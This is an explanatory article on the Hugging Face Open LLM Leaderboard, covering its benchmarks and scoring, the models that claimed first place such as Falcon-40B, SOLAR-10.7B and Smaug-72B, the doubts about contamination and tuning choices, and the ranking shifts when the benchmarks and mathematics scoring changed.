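# Models that topped the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard and how the rankings were used in marketing

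## How the leaderboard ranked models and which ones came first

The Open LLM Leaderboard was a public ranking of language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Hugging Face, a company whose website is the largest platform for sharing AI models, ran it from 2023 to March 2025. Developers submitted their models, and Hugging Face ran the same tests on each one and ranked them by their average score. Developers that announced they had reached first place included the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a state research institute in Abu Dhabi; the South Korean startup Upstage; the American company Abacus.AI; and the Chinese technology group Alibaba.

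The leaderboard ranked only open-weight models, which are models whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence allows people to do with them. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and the "40B" in Falcon-40B means it has 40 billion of them. Developers make a base model (or pretrained model) by training on a very large body of general text, which takes a great deal of computing power. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, often to make it better at following instructions. This usually costs far less, as Hugging Face explained in *2023, year of open LLMs* (2023), so small teams could enter improved versions of models that Meta or Alibaba had paid to train.

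Hugging Face started the leaderboard because one of its teams tried in 2023 to reproduce and compare the published benchmark results of several models and found it close to impossible. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, and developers routinely quoted benchmark results when they released a model. The scores came without code to reproduce them, and most developers had picked the prompts or settings that gave their own model the best chance, according to Hugging Face's June 2024 post *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. The scoring code alone could also change a result substantially. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs for scoring MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and Meta's LLaMA-65B got 63.7% from one and 48.8% from another.

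So the team decided to run all the tests itself, giving every model the same questions in the same order. That ruled out commercial models such as GPT-4. Hugging Face explained on the leaderboard's help page, *Open LLM Leaderboard*, that the owner of a closed model can change it at any time behind its interface, and that the company could not run such a model on its own machines.

### From submission to rank

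A developer first uploaded the model's parameters to Hugging Face's site. The parameters had to be public and load with a stable version of the company's standard software. Hugging Face also asked for an open licence and a completed model card, the page that describes the model. The developer then submitted the model's name and chose the numerical precision at which it should run. Lower precision saves memory and can change the score, which is why some models appeared on the list more than once. Each submission created a public request file showing the evaluation's progress.

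The model then waited in a queue. In version 1, which lasted until Hugging Face replaced all the benchmarks in June 2024, the company tested models in the order they were submitted, using spare time on its research computing cluster. It ran the tests with the evaluation harness, open-source software from the non-profit research lab EleutherAI, and called the leaderboard "just a wrapper" around it. Apart from occasional updates, Hugging Face kept the harness at a fixed version so that every model was tested with the same code.

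Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and for these the model never had to write anything. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. The harness fed in a question, usually with some solved examples in front of it, and compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the permitted answers. On most tests the most probable answer counted as the model's choice. Version 1 came to use six benchmarks:

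- ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge: grade-school science questions, each with 25 solved examples in front. The harness corrected for the length of the answers, because longer ones are less probable simply for being longer.
- HellaSwag: picking the most plausible continuation of a described situation, with 10 examples. People get about 95% right.
- MMLU: four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, with 5 examples. The score was the average over the subjects.
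- TruthfulQA: questions that tempt a model to repeat falsehoods common on the internet. The score was the share of probability that went to true answers. Hugging Face listed it as having no examples, though the harness always inserted six.
- Winogrande: choosing which of two words fits a gap in a sentence, with 5 examples.
- GSM8K: grade-school mathematics problems in words, with 5 examples. Here the model did have to write out an answer.

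ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA were the leaderboard's only benchmarks until November 2023. That month, in *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update*, the Hugging Face employee clefourrier (2023) announced the addition of Winogrande, GSM8K and a reading test called DROP, after a re-run of more than 2,000 models. DROP lasted about three weeks. Most models scored below 10 out of 100 on it, and in *Open LLM Leaderboard: DROP deep dive*, Hugging Face traced this to faults in the scoring. For instance, the evaluation software cut off every answer at the first full stop, so a correct 12.25 became 12. Getting valid results would have meant re-running more than half of the examples, so Hugging Face removed the test instead. The leaderboard then used the six remaining benchmarks from about the start of December 2023 until June 2024.

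The average score was the plain mean of the benchmark scores. Abacus.AI's Smaug-72B, for which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024), in *Smaug arrives!*, published the individual results, got 76.02 on ARC, 89.27 on HellaSwag, 77.15 on MMLU, 76.67 on TruthfulQA, 85.08 on Winogrande and 78.70 on GSM8K:

(76.02 + 89.27 + 77.15 + 76.67 + 85.08 + 78.70) / 6 = 80.48

The leaderboard ranked models by their average benchmark score. Each benchmark had the same weight, however many questions or subjects it contained, so with six benchmarks, a gain of six points on one raised the average by one point. Leads were often about one point. When Upstage took first place in August 2023, it was 0.9 points ahead of the previous leader, equivalent to 3.6 points on one of the four benchmarks then in use.

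Hugging Face published each model's scores along with its output on each question, and the *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* still holds about 7,000 datasets, most of them detailed results for a single model. Listed scores could change later. When Weyaxi asked in the forum thread *About GSM8K Scores* why some models' results were rising, staff replied that a bug had lowered the GSM8K scores of about 150 models, which they were re-testing. Users could also flag a model they suspected of training on the test questions or of being an unattributed copy of someone else's. Hugging Face advised that visitors should probably ignore flagged models.

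### The models announced as number one

Competition for the top of the list grew quickly. Upstage (2023) counted over 300 models on it in July 2023. By June 2024 Hugging Face had evaluated more than 7,500, and more than 2 million people had visited the leaderboard in ten months. About 300,000 people a month were using it or contributing submissions and comments. By the time Hugging Face archived the project, its evaluation team put the total at over 11,000 models.

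Most of the dated claims to first place come from the developers themselves. TII made two, in *UAE's Falcon 40B Dominates Leaderboard* (2023) and *Technology Innovation Institute Introduces World's Most Powerful Open LLM* (2023), but didn't give an average score in either. Upstage announced its 30B model in a press release, and two of its engineers discussed the 70B model in an interview Upstage published in September 2023. The journalist Lee reported the rise of Upstage's SOLAR in *Korean LLM Solar tops ranking of best open source models*. The developer Freewheelin never claimed first place, but its *Model Card for free-evo-qwen72b-v0.8* (2024) lists an average of 81.28 for May 2024, and the highest average in Hugging Face's archived version 1 results is 81.3.

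| Date | Model (developer) | Base model | Average score | Benchmarks | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29 May 2023 | Falcon-40B (TII) | Itself a base model | Not given | Original four | TII |
| June to mid-July 2023 | *Gap: possibly LLaMA (Meta)* | Itself a base model | Not given | Original four | Hugging Face |
| 19 July 2023 | Upstage 30B (Upstage) | LLaMA | 64.7 | Original four | Upstage |
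| Late July 2023 | Stable Beluga 2 (Stability AI) | Llama 2 70B | 71.4 | Original four | Upstage |
| 1 August 2023 | Upstage 70B (Upstage) | Llama 2 70B | 72.3 | Original four | Upstage |
| 6 September 2023 | Falcon-180B (TII), first among pretrained models only | Itself a base model | Not given | Original four | TII |
| September to mid-December 2023 | *Gap* | | | | |
| December 2023 | SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (Upstage) | SOLAR-10.7B | 74.2 | Six | Lee |
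| Late December 2023 to January 2024 | *Gap* | | | | |
| February 2024 | Smaug-72B (Abacus.AI) | Qwen-72B, by way of MoMo-72B | 80.48 | Six | Pal and colleagues |
| March to April 2024 | *Gap* | | | | |
| 4 May 2024 | free-evo-qwen72b-v0.8 (Freewheelin), inferred from the archive | Several Qwen models | 81.28 | Six | Freewheelin |
| June 2024 | Qwen2-72B-Instruct (Alibaba), first on the opening list of version 2 | Qwen2-72B | 43.02 | Version 2 | Hugging Face |

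Upstage's claim that its 30B model ranked first is shaky. In its press release of 19 July, the company announced first place but also described the model's score of 64.7 as "following closely behind" Meta's Llama 2 70B, which came out the same day. Turing Post's *A Deep Dive Into LLaMA, Falcon, Llama 2* (2023) also ranked Llama 2 70B first for July. Upstage later reported a score of 67 for the 30B model and wrote that it had beaten Llama 2 70B. Hugging Face was changing its MMLU scoring around that time, which may account for the higher score. The 30B model most likely led for some days in July, but it cannot have led for long, because Stable Beluga 2 had reached 71.4 before the end of the month.

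Hugging Face labelled every entry by type (pretrained, fine-tuned and so on) and showed its number of parameters, so a model could also rank first within its type or size class. TII's Falcon-180B led the pretrained category, which excludes every fine-tuned model. The overall leader that week may still have been Upstage's fine-tuned 70B model. Pal and colleagues called Smaug-34B, with an average of 77.29, the best 34B model at its release, but on that evidence it was never first overall.

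It is hard to establish which model led at every point. After Falcon-40B came out, Hugging Face's post on MMLU scoring called LLaMA the "current top model". Either Falcon-40B had already lost the lead, or Hugging Face was describing the list as it stood when users first complained about LLaMA's scores. Hugging Face's chart data shows the record-holder on each benchmark from August 2023 to May 2024, but this helps only a little, because a model could hold the ARC record without having the best average. The early dates in the data are also unreliable, because unrelated models share an October 2023 timestamp to the second, which looks like the result of a batch job.

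Some models are plausible candidates for having led the overall ranking, though the evidence here doesn't establish that any of them did. Lee reported Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen model directly behind SOLAR, so it may well have led just before SOLAR arrived. Versions of MoMo-72B, the model that Abacus.AI fine-tuned into Smaug, set the GSM8K record three times in January 2024. In March, Rhea-72b-v0.5 scored 79.78 on ARC, within a tenth of a point of Freewheelin's later result.

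Averages from before and after the leaderboard added Winogrande and GSM8K are not directly comparable. Upstage scored 72.3 in August 2023 and 74.2 in December, but only the December average includes those two tests. Their effect varied a lot from model to model. llama-2-13b-OpenOrca_20w, a small fine-tune of Llama 2 in the archive, scored only 12.66 on GSM8K and averaged 55.28 on all six benchmarks, but would have averaged 60.46 on the original four. Smaug-72B's average was higher on all six, at 80.48, than on the original four, at 79.78.

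Version 2 scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones, because Hugging Face introduced harder tests and rescaled the scores so that random guessing earned nothing. On a test with two options per question, for example, a raw score of 50 became 0. Qwen2-72B-Instruct led with 43.02, more than six points ahead of Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct at 36.67, though its score was little more than half of Smaug-72B's in February.

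## What put Falcon-40B, SOLAR-10.7B and Smaug-72B on top

Falcon-40B probably reached first place in May 2023 because of how the evaluation harness scored the MMLU benchmark. After Hugging Face corrected the scoring, Meta's older LLaMA-65B was ahead on all four tests. SOLAR-10.7B and Smaug-72B overtook their rivals through fine-tuning, which raised their TruthfulQA scores a lot but barely raised their MMLU scores.

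### Falcon-40B and the scoring of MMLU

TII named LLaMA-65B among the models that Falcon-40B had beaten. Users soon noticed that LLaMA's MMLU score on the leaderboard was far below the one in Meta's own paper. To find out why, Hugging Face ran its comparison of three scoring programs. All three put the same questions to the model in slightly different wording, but they read off the answer differently:

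- Answer letter by probability: the original code, from the Berkeley team that developed MMLU, compared the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token and took the highest. A model could earn the point even if its most probable next word was something else entirely.
- Generated letter: HELM, a set of evaluations from Stanford, took the most probable token from the model's whole vocabulary. If that token wasn't the correct letter, the model got nothing.
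- Probability of the full answer text: the version of EleutherAI's harness behind the first leaderboard scores combined the probabilities of all the tokens in each answer, the letter and the words after it, and took the most probable answer.

When the program scores the full text of each option, the wording also affects the result. A model can rate C as the most probable letter and still assign a higher probability to the full text of option B than to that of option C.

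Falcon-40B beat LLaMA-65B by 52.7 to 48.8 on the leaderboard's evaluation code. On the original code, it lost by 55.8 to 63.6 and also trailed the smaller LLaMA-30B, which scored 58.4. HELM's results were close to the original code's. Scores were also closer together on the leaderboard's code. The eight models Hugging Face compared ranged from 33.3 to 52.7 on it and from 25.4 to 63.6 on the original code, where random guessing would score about 25.

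MMLU made up a quarter of the average score at the time, so switching to the original code changed the averages as follows:

LLaMA-65B: (63.6 − 48.8) / 4 = 3.7 points

Falcon-40B: (55.8 − 52.7) / 4 = 0.8 points

The switch therefore moved LLaMA-65B up by 2.9 points relative to Falcon-40B, a large shift given how narrow the leads usually were.

A bug may have caused part of LLaMA's low score. In the forum thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, itanh0b reported that the old harness handled tokens incorrectly for LLaMA-based models, apparently where the question joined the answer. Hugging Face's comparison doesn't separate this bug from the effect of scoring the full text. EleutherAI's contributors changed the harness to match the original MMLU code, and Hugging Face re-ran the models. Hugging Face then confirmed in that thread and another, *Interesting stats*, that the leaderboard showed the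 correct results.

In *Adding Evaluation Results*, an automated account called leaderboard-pr-bot later copied Falcon-40B's corrected scores onto the model's page. It did the same for LLaMA-65B. The averages below are for the original four benchmarks.

| Model | ARC | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Average of four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-65B | 63.48 | 86.09 | 63.93 | 43.43 | 64.23 |
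| Falcon-40B | 61.86 | 85.28 | 56.89 | 41.65 | 61.42 |

In July 2023 Turing Post ranked both LLaMA-65B and LLaMA-30B above Falcon-40B. The gap grew after Hugging Face added Winogrande and GSM8K. Falcon-40B averaged 58.07 on the six benchmarks, while another copy of LLaMA-65B averaged 63.99, according to a separate post also called *Adding Evaluation Results*. Most of that difference came from GSM8K, where Falcon scored 21.46 and the LLaMA copy 44.81.

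Putting the old MMLU scores back into the table gives a rough estimate of the averages in May, 60.37 for Falcon-40B and 60.45 for LLaMA-65B. These are nearly tied, and the scores on the other three tests may have changed slightly since May, so Falcon-40B could well have been first when TII announced it, though probably by a small margin. Such a close result would also explain why Hugging Face could call LLaMA the top model soon afterwards.

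### SOLAR-10.7B

Upstage's SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct took first place in December 2023 with an average of 74.20. Alibaba's Qwen-72B, a base model nearly seven times as large, averaged 73.60. *SOLAR 10.7B* (Kim, Park et al., 2023) presented the model mainly as a success for depth up-scaling, Upstage's method of making a larger model out of a smaller one.

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which processes the output of the one before. Upstage copied Mistral 7B, a 32-layer model from the French company Mistral AI. Upstage then removed the last 8 layers from the original and the first 8 from the copy, and joined the two remaining 24-layer stacks into a model with 48 layers and 10.7 billion parameters. Joining two complete copies would have sent the output of layer 32 into layer 1, which normally comes first. With the cut, layer 24 feeds into layer 9, and Kim and colleagues reasoned that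 this smaller jump would let the model make better use of its existing parameters.

The join still made the enlarged model perform worse than Mistral 7B at first, but it recovered once Upstage trained it further on general text. The finished base model averaged 66.04, about five points above Mistral 7B's 60.97. Kim and colleagues' ablations (experiments that add or remove one component at a time) cover only the fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of that gain came from the extra layers and how much from the extra training.

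The base model was still 7.56 points behind Qwen-72B, so the fine-tuning had to make up the rest. Upstage did it in three steps:

1. Instruction tuning, on questions with model answers. Upstage used two public datasets and added mathematics problems that it had made by rephrasing questions and answers from MATH, a separate mathematics benchmark.
2. Preference tuning with DPO, which trains the model on pairs of answers to favour the preferred one. For the mathematics pairs, Upstage treated its rephrased answer as the better one and the original as the worse, on the guess that rephrasing had improved it.
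3. Merging. Upstage trained two candidates with slightly different settings, one stronger at mathematics and the other at most of the remaining tests, and averaged their parameters.

| Version of SOLAR | Average of six | ARC | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 66.04 | 61.95 | 65.48 | 45.04 | 55.50 |
| After instruction tuning | 70.03 | 65.87 | 65.31 | 57.93 | 64.14 |
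| After preference tuning, no mathematics pairs | 73.06 | 71.42 | 66.14 | 72.04 | 58.83 |
| After preference tuning, with mathematics pairs | 73.42 | 71.50 | 65.97 | 71.71 | 60.27 |
| Final merged model | 74.20 | 71.08 | 66.21 | 71.43 | 64.75 |

Preference tuning moved SOLAR from below Qwen-72B to first place. Without it, the best version of SOLAR, a merge of two instruction-tuned models, averaged 71.11. In the ablation with no mathematics pairs, preference tuning raised the average from 70.03 to 73.06. TruthfulQA rose by 14.11 points, which accounts for 2.35 of the 3.03 points gained, while GSM8K fell by 5.31. Adding the mathematics pairs recovered only a little of the GSM8K loss.

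Merging helped much less. The better of the two final candidates averaged 73.73 before the merge, already just above Qwen-72B, and the merged model scored 74.00 in the ablations. Kim and colleagues listed the same model at 74.20 in their main results, mostly because of a higher Winogrande score. They didn't explain the 0.20-point difference, which equals a third of SOLAR's lead.

That lead of 0.60 points over Qwen-72B was the net result of much larger differences, here in the order ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA, Winogrande and GSM8K:

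(5.89 + 2.22 − 11.16 + 11.24 + 1.10 − 5.68) / 6 = 0.60

SOLAR was far behind Qwen-72B on general knowledge (MMLU) and clearly behind on mathematics, but its lead on TruthfulQA almost exactly cancelled the MMLU deficit. Without TruthfulQA, Qwen-72B would have led by 76.28 to 74.76. SOLAR had also been carefully tuned, while Qwen-72B was a base model with no tuning. The result showed that a small model with good fine-tuning could outscore a large base model on this average, which is an achievement but a narrower one than being the better model overall.

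Upstage went to some trouble to rule out contamination. Its model card, *SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct-v1.0*, noted that some leaderboard models had recently had contamination problems. The company used no GSM8K questions when generating its mathematics data. It also listed ARC, HellaSwag, GSM8K, Winogrande and DROP as tasks it had filtered out of its training data where applicable. The list doesn't include MMLU or TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA omission matters more because so much of SOLAR's score came from that test, though the datasets that Upstage filtered may not have contained either one.

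Upstage then ran a public contamination test, which compares a model with a reference model and gives a score for each benchmark. Upstage treated scores above 0.9 as a sign of likely contamination. SOLAR scored 0.06 on ARC, 0.15 on MMLU, 0.28 on TruthfulQA and 0.70 on GSM8K, and the tool didn't support HellaSwag or Winogrande. Kim and colleagues suggested that the GSM8K score was higher because the mathematics training data resembled the test. They used SOLAR's own base model as the reference, which is reasonable for checking the fine-tuning data but could miss test questions already in the base model's training data. On the whole the evidence favours Upstage, and there is no sign that test questions produced the TruthfulQA gain.

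Upstage also warned that it had tuned the model mainly for single exchanges, which made it less suitable for chat. The leaderboard didn't test conversation, so this limitation didn't lower SOLAR's rank.

### Smaug-72B

Abacus.AI's Smaug-72B was built from Qwen-72B through three rounds of fine-tuning. According to the model card for *MoMo-72B-lora-1.8.7-DPO*, Moreh, a company that sells a platform for training large models, instruction-tuned Qwen-72B and then applied DPO, reaching an average score of 78.55. Abacus.AI preference-tuned that model again and reached 80.48.

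For this last step, Abacus.AI used its own variant of DPO, DPO-Positive (DPOP). DPO trains a model to widen the gap between the probabilities of the preferred answer and the rejected one. The model can do this while making both answers less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls further. According to the project's repository, *Smaug arrives!*, this happens when the two answers are nearly identical, such as two solutions to a math problem that differ in one number. DPOP changes the training objective so that the preferred answer doesn't become less probable. Pal and colleagues reported that DPOP also beat DPO on datasets where the two answers were very different.

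Smaug's average was 6.88 points above Qwen-72B's, but Moreh had already made 4.95 points of that gain.

| Benchmark | Qwen-72B | Change by Moreh | Change by Abacus.AI | Smaug-72B | Total change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC | 65.19 | +5.63 | +5.20 | 76.02 | +10.83 |
| HellaSwag | 85.94 | +0.02 | +3.31 | 89.27 | +3.33 |
| MMLU | 77.37 | −0.24 | +0.02 | 77.15 | −0.22 |
| TruthfulQA | 60.19 | +14.52 | +1.96 | 76.67 | +16.48 |
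| Winogrande | 82.48 | +1.58 | +1.02 | 85.08 | +2.60 |
| GSM8K | 70.43 | +8.19 | +0.08 | 78.70 | +8.27 |
| Average | 73.60 | +4.95 | +1.93 | 80.48 | +6.88 |

As with SOLAR, the largest gain was on TruthfulQA, and general knowledge didn't improve. But Abacus.AI's own contribution was large enough to matter for the ranking. Pal and colleagues put Smaug nearly 2% ahead of the next-best open model, and MoMo-72B was 1.93 points behind Smaug, so Smaug may well have overtaken the model it was built on.

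Users on Hugging Face's forum soon questioned Smaug's rank. In *Model is Overaligned, Unusable and gamed for the leaderboard*, distantquant accused Abacus.AI of sacrificing a useful model for first place, whether by cheating or through ignorance. The main evidence was Smaug's score of 7.75 out of 10 on MT-Bench, against 8.4 for miqu, a 70-billion-parameter model also on Hugging Face. MT-Bench uses GPT-4 to grade answers to multi-turn questions (LMSYS, *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8*, 2023).

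The critic also cited EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, and first gave Smaug's score as 70.96. That figure came from a faulty test of compressed copies, and distantquant corrected it to 79.75, much closer to miqu's 82.91. Abacus.AI's representative replied that the corrected score was near the top for open models and undermined the complaint. The representative also wrote that the company had built Smaug to try out the new tuning method and improve reasoning, and had paid less attention to conversation. Smaug did score better on the first turn of MT-Bench (8.18) than on the second (7.34).

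Other users reported worse problems. In *Bad model*, ChuckMcSneed posted answers that kept repeating the same phrase, but these came from a compressed copy that Abacus.AI hadn't made. In the first thread, a user who had run the uncompressed model also found stray text in its answers. Abacus.AI replied to ChuckMcSneed with coherent sample outputs and admitted that some were wrong. In one, Smaug listed the 35 ways to roll at least 3 with two dice, counted them as 30 and gave the probability as 5/6.

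These examples and the MT-Bench gap suggest that Smaug was not the best model to talk to, but they don't show that Abacus.AI built it for the leaderboard. A model can be good at multiple-choice questions and mediocre at conversation without anyone planning it.

The training data is better evidence. Abacus.AI made preference pairs from the mathematics dataset MetaMath and from ARC and HellaSwag, which are both leaderboard benchmarks. Those two benchmarks accounted for nearly three quarters of Abacus.AI's gain over MoMo-72B. Upstage had filtered tasks from both benchmarks out of SOLAR's data, and Moreh, which developed MoMo-72B, said it had not used the test or training sets of any benchmark.

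When a user asked whether Abacus.AI had trained on test questions, the company replied that its datasets came from the "train and val parts" of ARC and HellaSwag. Benchmark creators usually divide their questions into a training set, a validation set for checking progress and a test set for the final score. Training on the training set is not strictly contamination, but practice on similar questions can raise a model's score without improving it much elsewhere.

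The reply doesn't make clear whether Abacus.AI trained on HellaSwag's validation pairs or only used them to check progress. Moreh's model card shows that Hugging Face scored ARC on the test portion but HellaSwag on the validation portion, so training on those pairs would have meant training on the leaderboard's own questions. The company also pointed to its contamination tests, but those covered only ARC, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. Removing the whole HellaSwag gain would lower Smaug's average by 0.55 points to 79.93. Smaug would still have been well ahead of MoMo-72B, but it would not have been the first open model above 80.

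Smaug's contamination score of 1.00 on GSM8K is less damning than it looks. Abacus.AI also got 1.00 for MoMo-72B, using a small Llama model as its reference, but Moreh reported 0.47 for the same model, so the score seems to depend heavily on how the tester sets up the tool. Llama-2-70B scored 0.89 in Abacus.AI's test, although Kim and colleagues listed its GSM8K result as only 54.06, so a high contamination score doesn't necessarily go with a high benchmark score. Smaug may still be contaminated on GSM8K, but Abacus.AI's tuning raised its GSM8K score by only 0.08 points. If test questions did inflate that score, they almost certainly got into the training data before Abacus.AI started work.

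## What happened to the ranks when the tests changed

Hugging Face changed the leaderboard's scoring twice in its last year, replacing all six benchmarks in June 2024 and re-scoring every model's mathematics answers in February 2025. Models built on Alibaba's Qwen led before and after each change, but many other models moved by dozens or hundreds of places.

### Why Hugging Face replaced the benchmarks

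One of Hugging Face's three reasons for starting again was that the old tests had become too easy. It said the best models were reaching human scores on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, which left little room to tell them apart. This was slightly exaggerated for HellaSwag, where Smaug-72B was still about six points below the human score.

Hugging Face said some newer models also showed signs of contamination, especially on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, because some fine-tuning datasets included material from those tests. SOLAR and Smaug had gained most on TruthfulQA, but Hugging Face didn't name any models, so its statement is not evidence against either of them in particular.

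Several research groups had also found wrong answers in MMLU's answer key. On GSM8K, the software treated a colon as the end of the answer, which penalised models that explained their working at length. Some models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, scored 0 on GSM8K because of problems like this but did well on the harder mathematics test that replaced it.

Version 2 used six new benchmarks:

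- MMLU-Pro: a harder, corrected version of MMLU, with ten options per question instead of four.
- GPQA: PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People have to request access to the questions, which makes them less likely to end up in training data.
- MuSR: murder mysteries and other reasoning puzzles, each about 1,000 words long.
- MATH Level 5: the hardest problems from a collection of high-school competition mathematics. The model has to write out its answer.
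- IFEval: instructions that software can check, such as including a certain keyword or using no capital letters.
- BBH (BIG-Bench Hard): 23 varied tasks, including logic, arithmetic and detecting sarcasm.

Hugging Face chose tests that it believed were mostly free of contamination at the time, but Upstage had already trained SOLAR on rephrased problems from one of them, MATH.

### Measuring scores from chance

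Version 2 rescaled each score before averaging so that random guessing earned nothing. The chance score in the formula is 50 with two options per question and 10 with ten:

normalised score = 100 × (raw score − chance score) / (100 − chance score)

Negative results became 0. IFEval and MATH have no options to guess from, so their scores stayed the same.

Hugging Face illustrated the effect with two imaginary models that take a two-option test and a written test. The formula gives these results:

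| Model | Two-option test, raw | Written test | Raw average | Two-option test, normalised | Normalised average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 52 | 0 | 26 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 40 | 10 | 25 | 0 | 5 |

Model A has the higher raw average, but both models score close to chance on the two-option test. Model B can solve some of the written problems, and it leads once the scores are normalised.

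Normalising also changes how much each test counts. One extra raw point adds 1.33 normalised points on GPQA, which has four answer options, and 1.11 on MMLU-Pro, which has ten. In Hugging Face's results table, normalising lowered the scores of 01.AI's base model Yi-1.5-34B from 36.6 to 15.4 on GPQA and from 46.7 to 40.7 on MMLU-Pro.

Even with normalised scores, some tests separated the models much more than others. Scores ranged from 0 to 90 on IFEval but only from 0 to 29.4 on GPQA, so IFEval could change the average much more. This helped models tuned to follow instructions. The chat version of Yi-1.5-34B averaged 33.4 and the base version 25.6, and IFEval accounts for 5.4 of the 7.7 points between them.

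### The first version 2 ranking

Re-running the major open models took 300 H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, according to a launch post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI models storm Hugging Face's LLM chatbot benchmark leaderboard*. The first top ten looked like this:

| Rank | Model | Developer | Built on Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Qwen2-72B-Instruct | Alibaba | Yes |
| 2 | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Meta | No |
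| 3 | Phi-3-medium-4k-instruct | Microsoft | No |
| 4 | Yi-1.5-34B-Chat | 01.AI | No |
| 5 | Command R+ | Cohere | No |
| 6 | Smaug-72B | Abacus.AI | Yes |
| 7 | Qwen1.5-110B | Alibaba | Yes |
| 8 | Qwen1.5-110B-Chat | Alibaba | Yes |
| 9 | Phi-3-small-128k-instruct | Microsoft | No |
| 10 | Yi-1.5-9B-Chat | 01.AI | No |

Meta's second-placed model scored a surprisingly low 4.92 on GPQA, compared with 19.67 for its base model. If it had matched the base model's GPQA score, its average would have risen from 36.67 to about 39.1, still well behind Qwen's 43.02.

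Elsewhere in the rankings, some models moved up or down by as many as 59 places, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models* from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Smaug-72B came sixth, and Hugging Face listed it among the models whose ranking had stayed relatively stable. None of the six tests was on the leaderboard when Abacus.AI tuned Smaug, and it still finished ahead of Alibaba's newer and larger Qwen1.5-110B. Its strong results were therefore not confined to the version 1 benchmarks, which counts in Abacus.AI's favour given the doubts about Smaug's training data.

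The exact rank means less, because Hugging Face started the new leaderboard with only a selection of models, the "maintainer's highlights", which the company and its users had picked by hand. Many of the roughly 7,500 models on version 1 had few users, even some near the top, and several had gone through more than 20 successive rounds of fine-tuning or merging. For models outside this selection, Hugging Face replaced the first-come queue with a vote among logged-in users.

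Freewheelin's merged Qwen model, which had outscored Smaug on version 1, was not in the new top ten. Neither were Qwen-72B and MoMo-72B, which Smaug was built on. These models may have scored lower, or Hugging Face may not have tested them yet. Without scores for Qwen-72B and MoMo-72B, it is impossible to tell how much of Smaug's result came from Abacus.AI's tuning and how much from Alibaba's base model.

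### Qwen's descendants overtake Qwen

Alibaba's next large model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, didn't take first place in September 2024, apparently because of the mathematics scoring. In *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, the user SandInTheDunes pointed out a large gap between the model's mathematics results and its base model's. SandInTheDunes passed on a report that the software had rejected correct answers, and expected a corrected score to put the model first by a wide margin.

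Other developers' versions of Qwen then moved ahead. In *CalmeRys-78B-Orpo-v0.1*, dfurman described the model of that name as the top-ranking one as of October 2024. It was MaziyarPanahi's calme-2.4-rys-78b, fine-tuned on just 1,500 rows of data. The calme model was probably a Qwen descendant too, since its 78 billion parameters match MaziyarPanahi's later enlarged versions of Qwen.

One of those later models, *calme-3.2-instruct-78b*, was probably the last to lead the ranking. Its developer, MaziyarPanahi, reported an average of 52.02, close to the highest average in Hugging Face's table, 52.1. MaziyarPanahi merged Qwen2.5-72B with itself to make a larger model, an approach similar to the one Upstage used for SOLAR, and then fine-tuned the result. MaziyarPanahi also reported an average of 51.20 for *calme-3.1-instruct-78b*, a related model made the same way.

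Qwen probably benefited from the number of models derived from it. By mid-2025 it had over 113,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, more than any other model, according to the company's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. The more versions people enter, the better the chance that one comes first, whether through a real improvement or luck.

### The mathematics rescoring

The problem SandInTheDunes had raised affected the whole list. To get credit on MATH, a model had to finish with a set sentence beginning "Final answer is". The software extracted the answer from that sentence, converted it into a mathematical expression and compared it with the correct one. A model that put its answer in a box instead, as mathematicians often do, got no credit.

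At first the leaderboard's staff defended this rule. They told SandInTheDunes that good models should be able to copy the format of the solved examples before a question, because users need this when, for instance, they want data written in a particular way. This skill is useful, but IFEval already tested whether models followed instructions, and MATH was supposed to test mathematics.

The rule didn't explain all of the errors. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) included an answer that used the required sentence but still lost the point, because the old software read the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as just 0. The software also failed to recognise 0.333333 as a match for 1/3.

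In February 2025 Hugging Face used a new program, Math-Verify, to re-score the mathematics test for all 3,751 models submitted to version 2. On average, each model got credit for 61 more of the 1,324 problems, and the mean score on the test rose by 4.66 points. This added only about 0.8 points to the overall average, but the gains were very uneven. Qwen models more than doubled their mathematics scores and DeepSeek's almost tripled, while models that had already used the expected format had much less to gain. Some models rose by 200 places or more.

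The top four models kept their ranks, so Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct did not take the first place that SandInTheDunes had predicted for it, though by then it faced stronger competition than in September. The order below fourth place changed considerably. Hugging Face reported that Qwen derivatives had become more common in the top 20, but gave no figure for the top ten.

### How small changes reorder models

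Both of these changes corrected real faults, but rankings can also shift when someone changes a detail that shouldn't matter. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 11 models on MMLU, using the same evaluation harness as the leaderboard. The researchers replaced the letters A to D with rare symbols, always put the correct answer in the same position, or scored each option without showing the model the others. These changes moved models by up to eight places.

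Some models were much more sensitive than others. Yi-6B, originally third, fell to seventh or eighth with the rare symbols and when the other options weren't shown. Mistral 7B never moved by more than two places. Alzahrani and colleagues suspected that the sensitive models had overfitted to the style of the test, but they couldn't check this because the training data isn't public.

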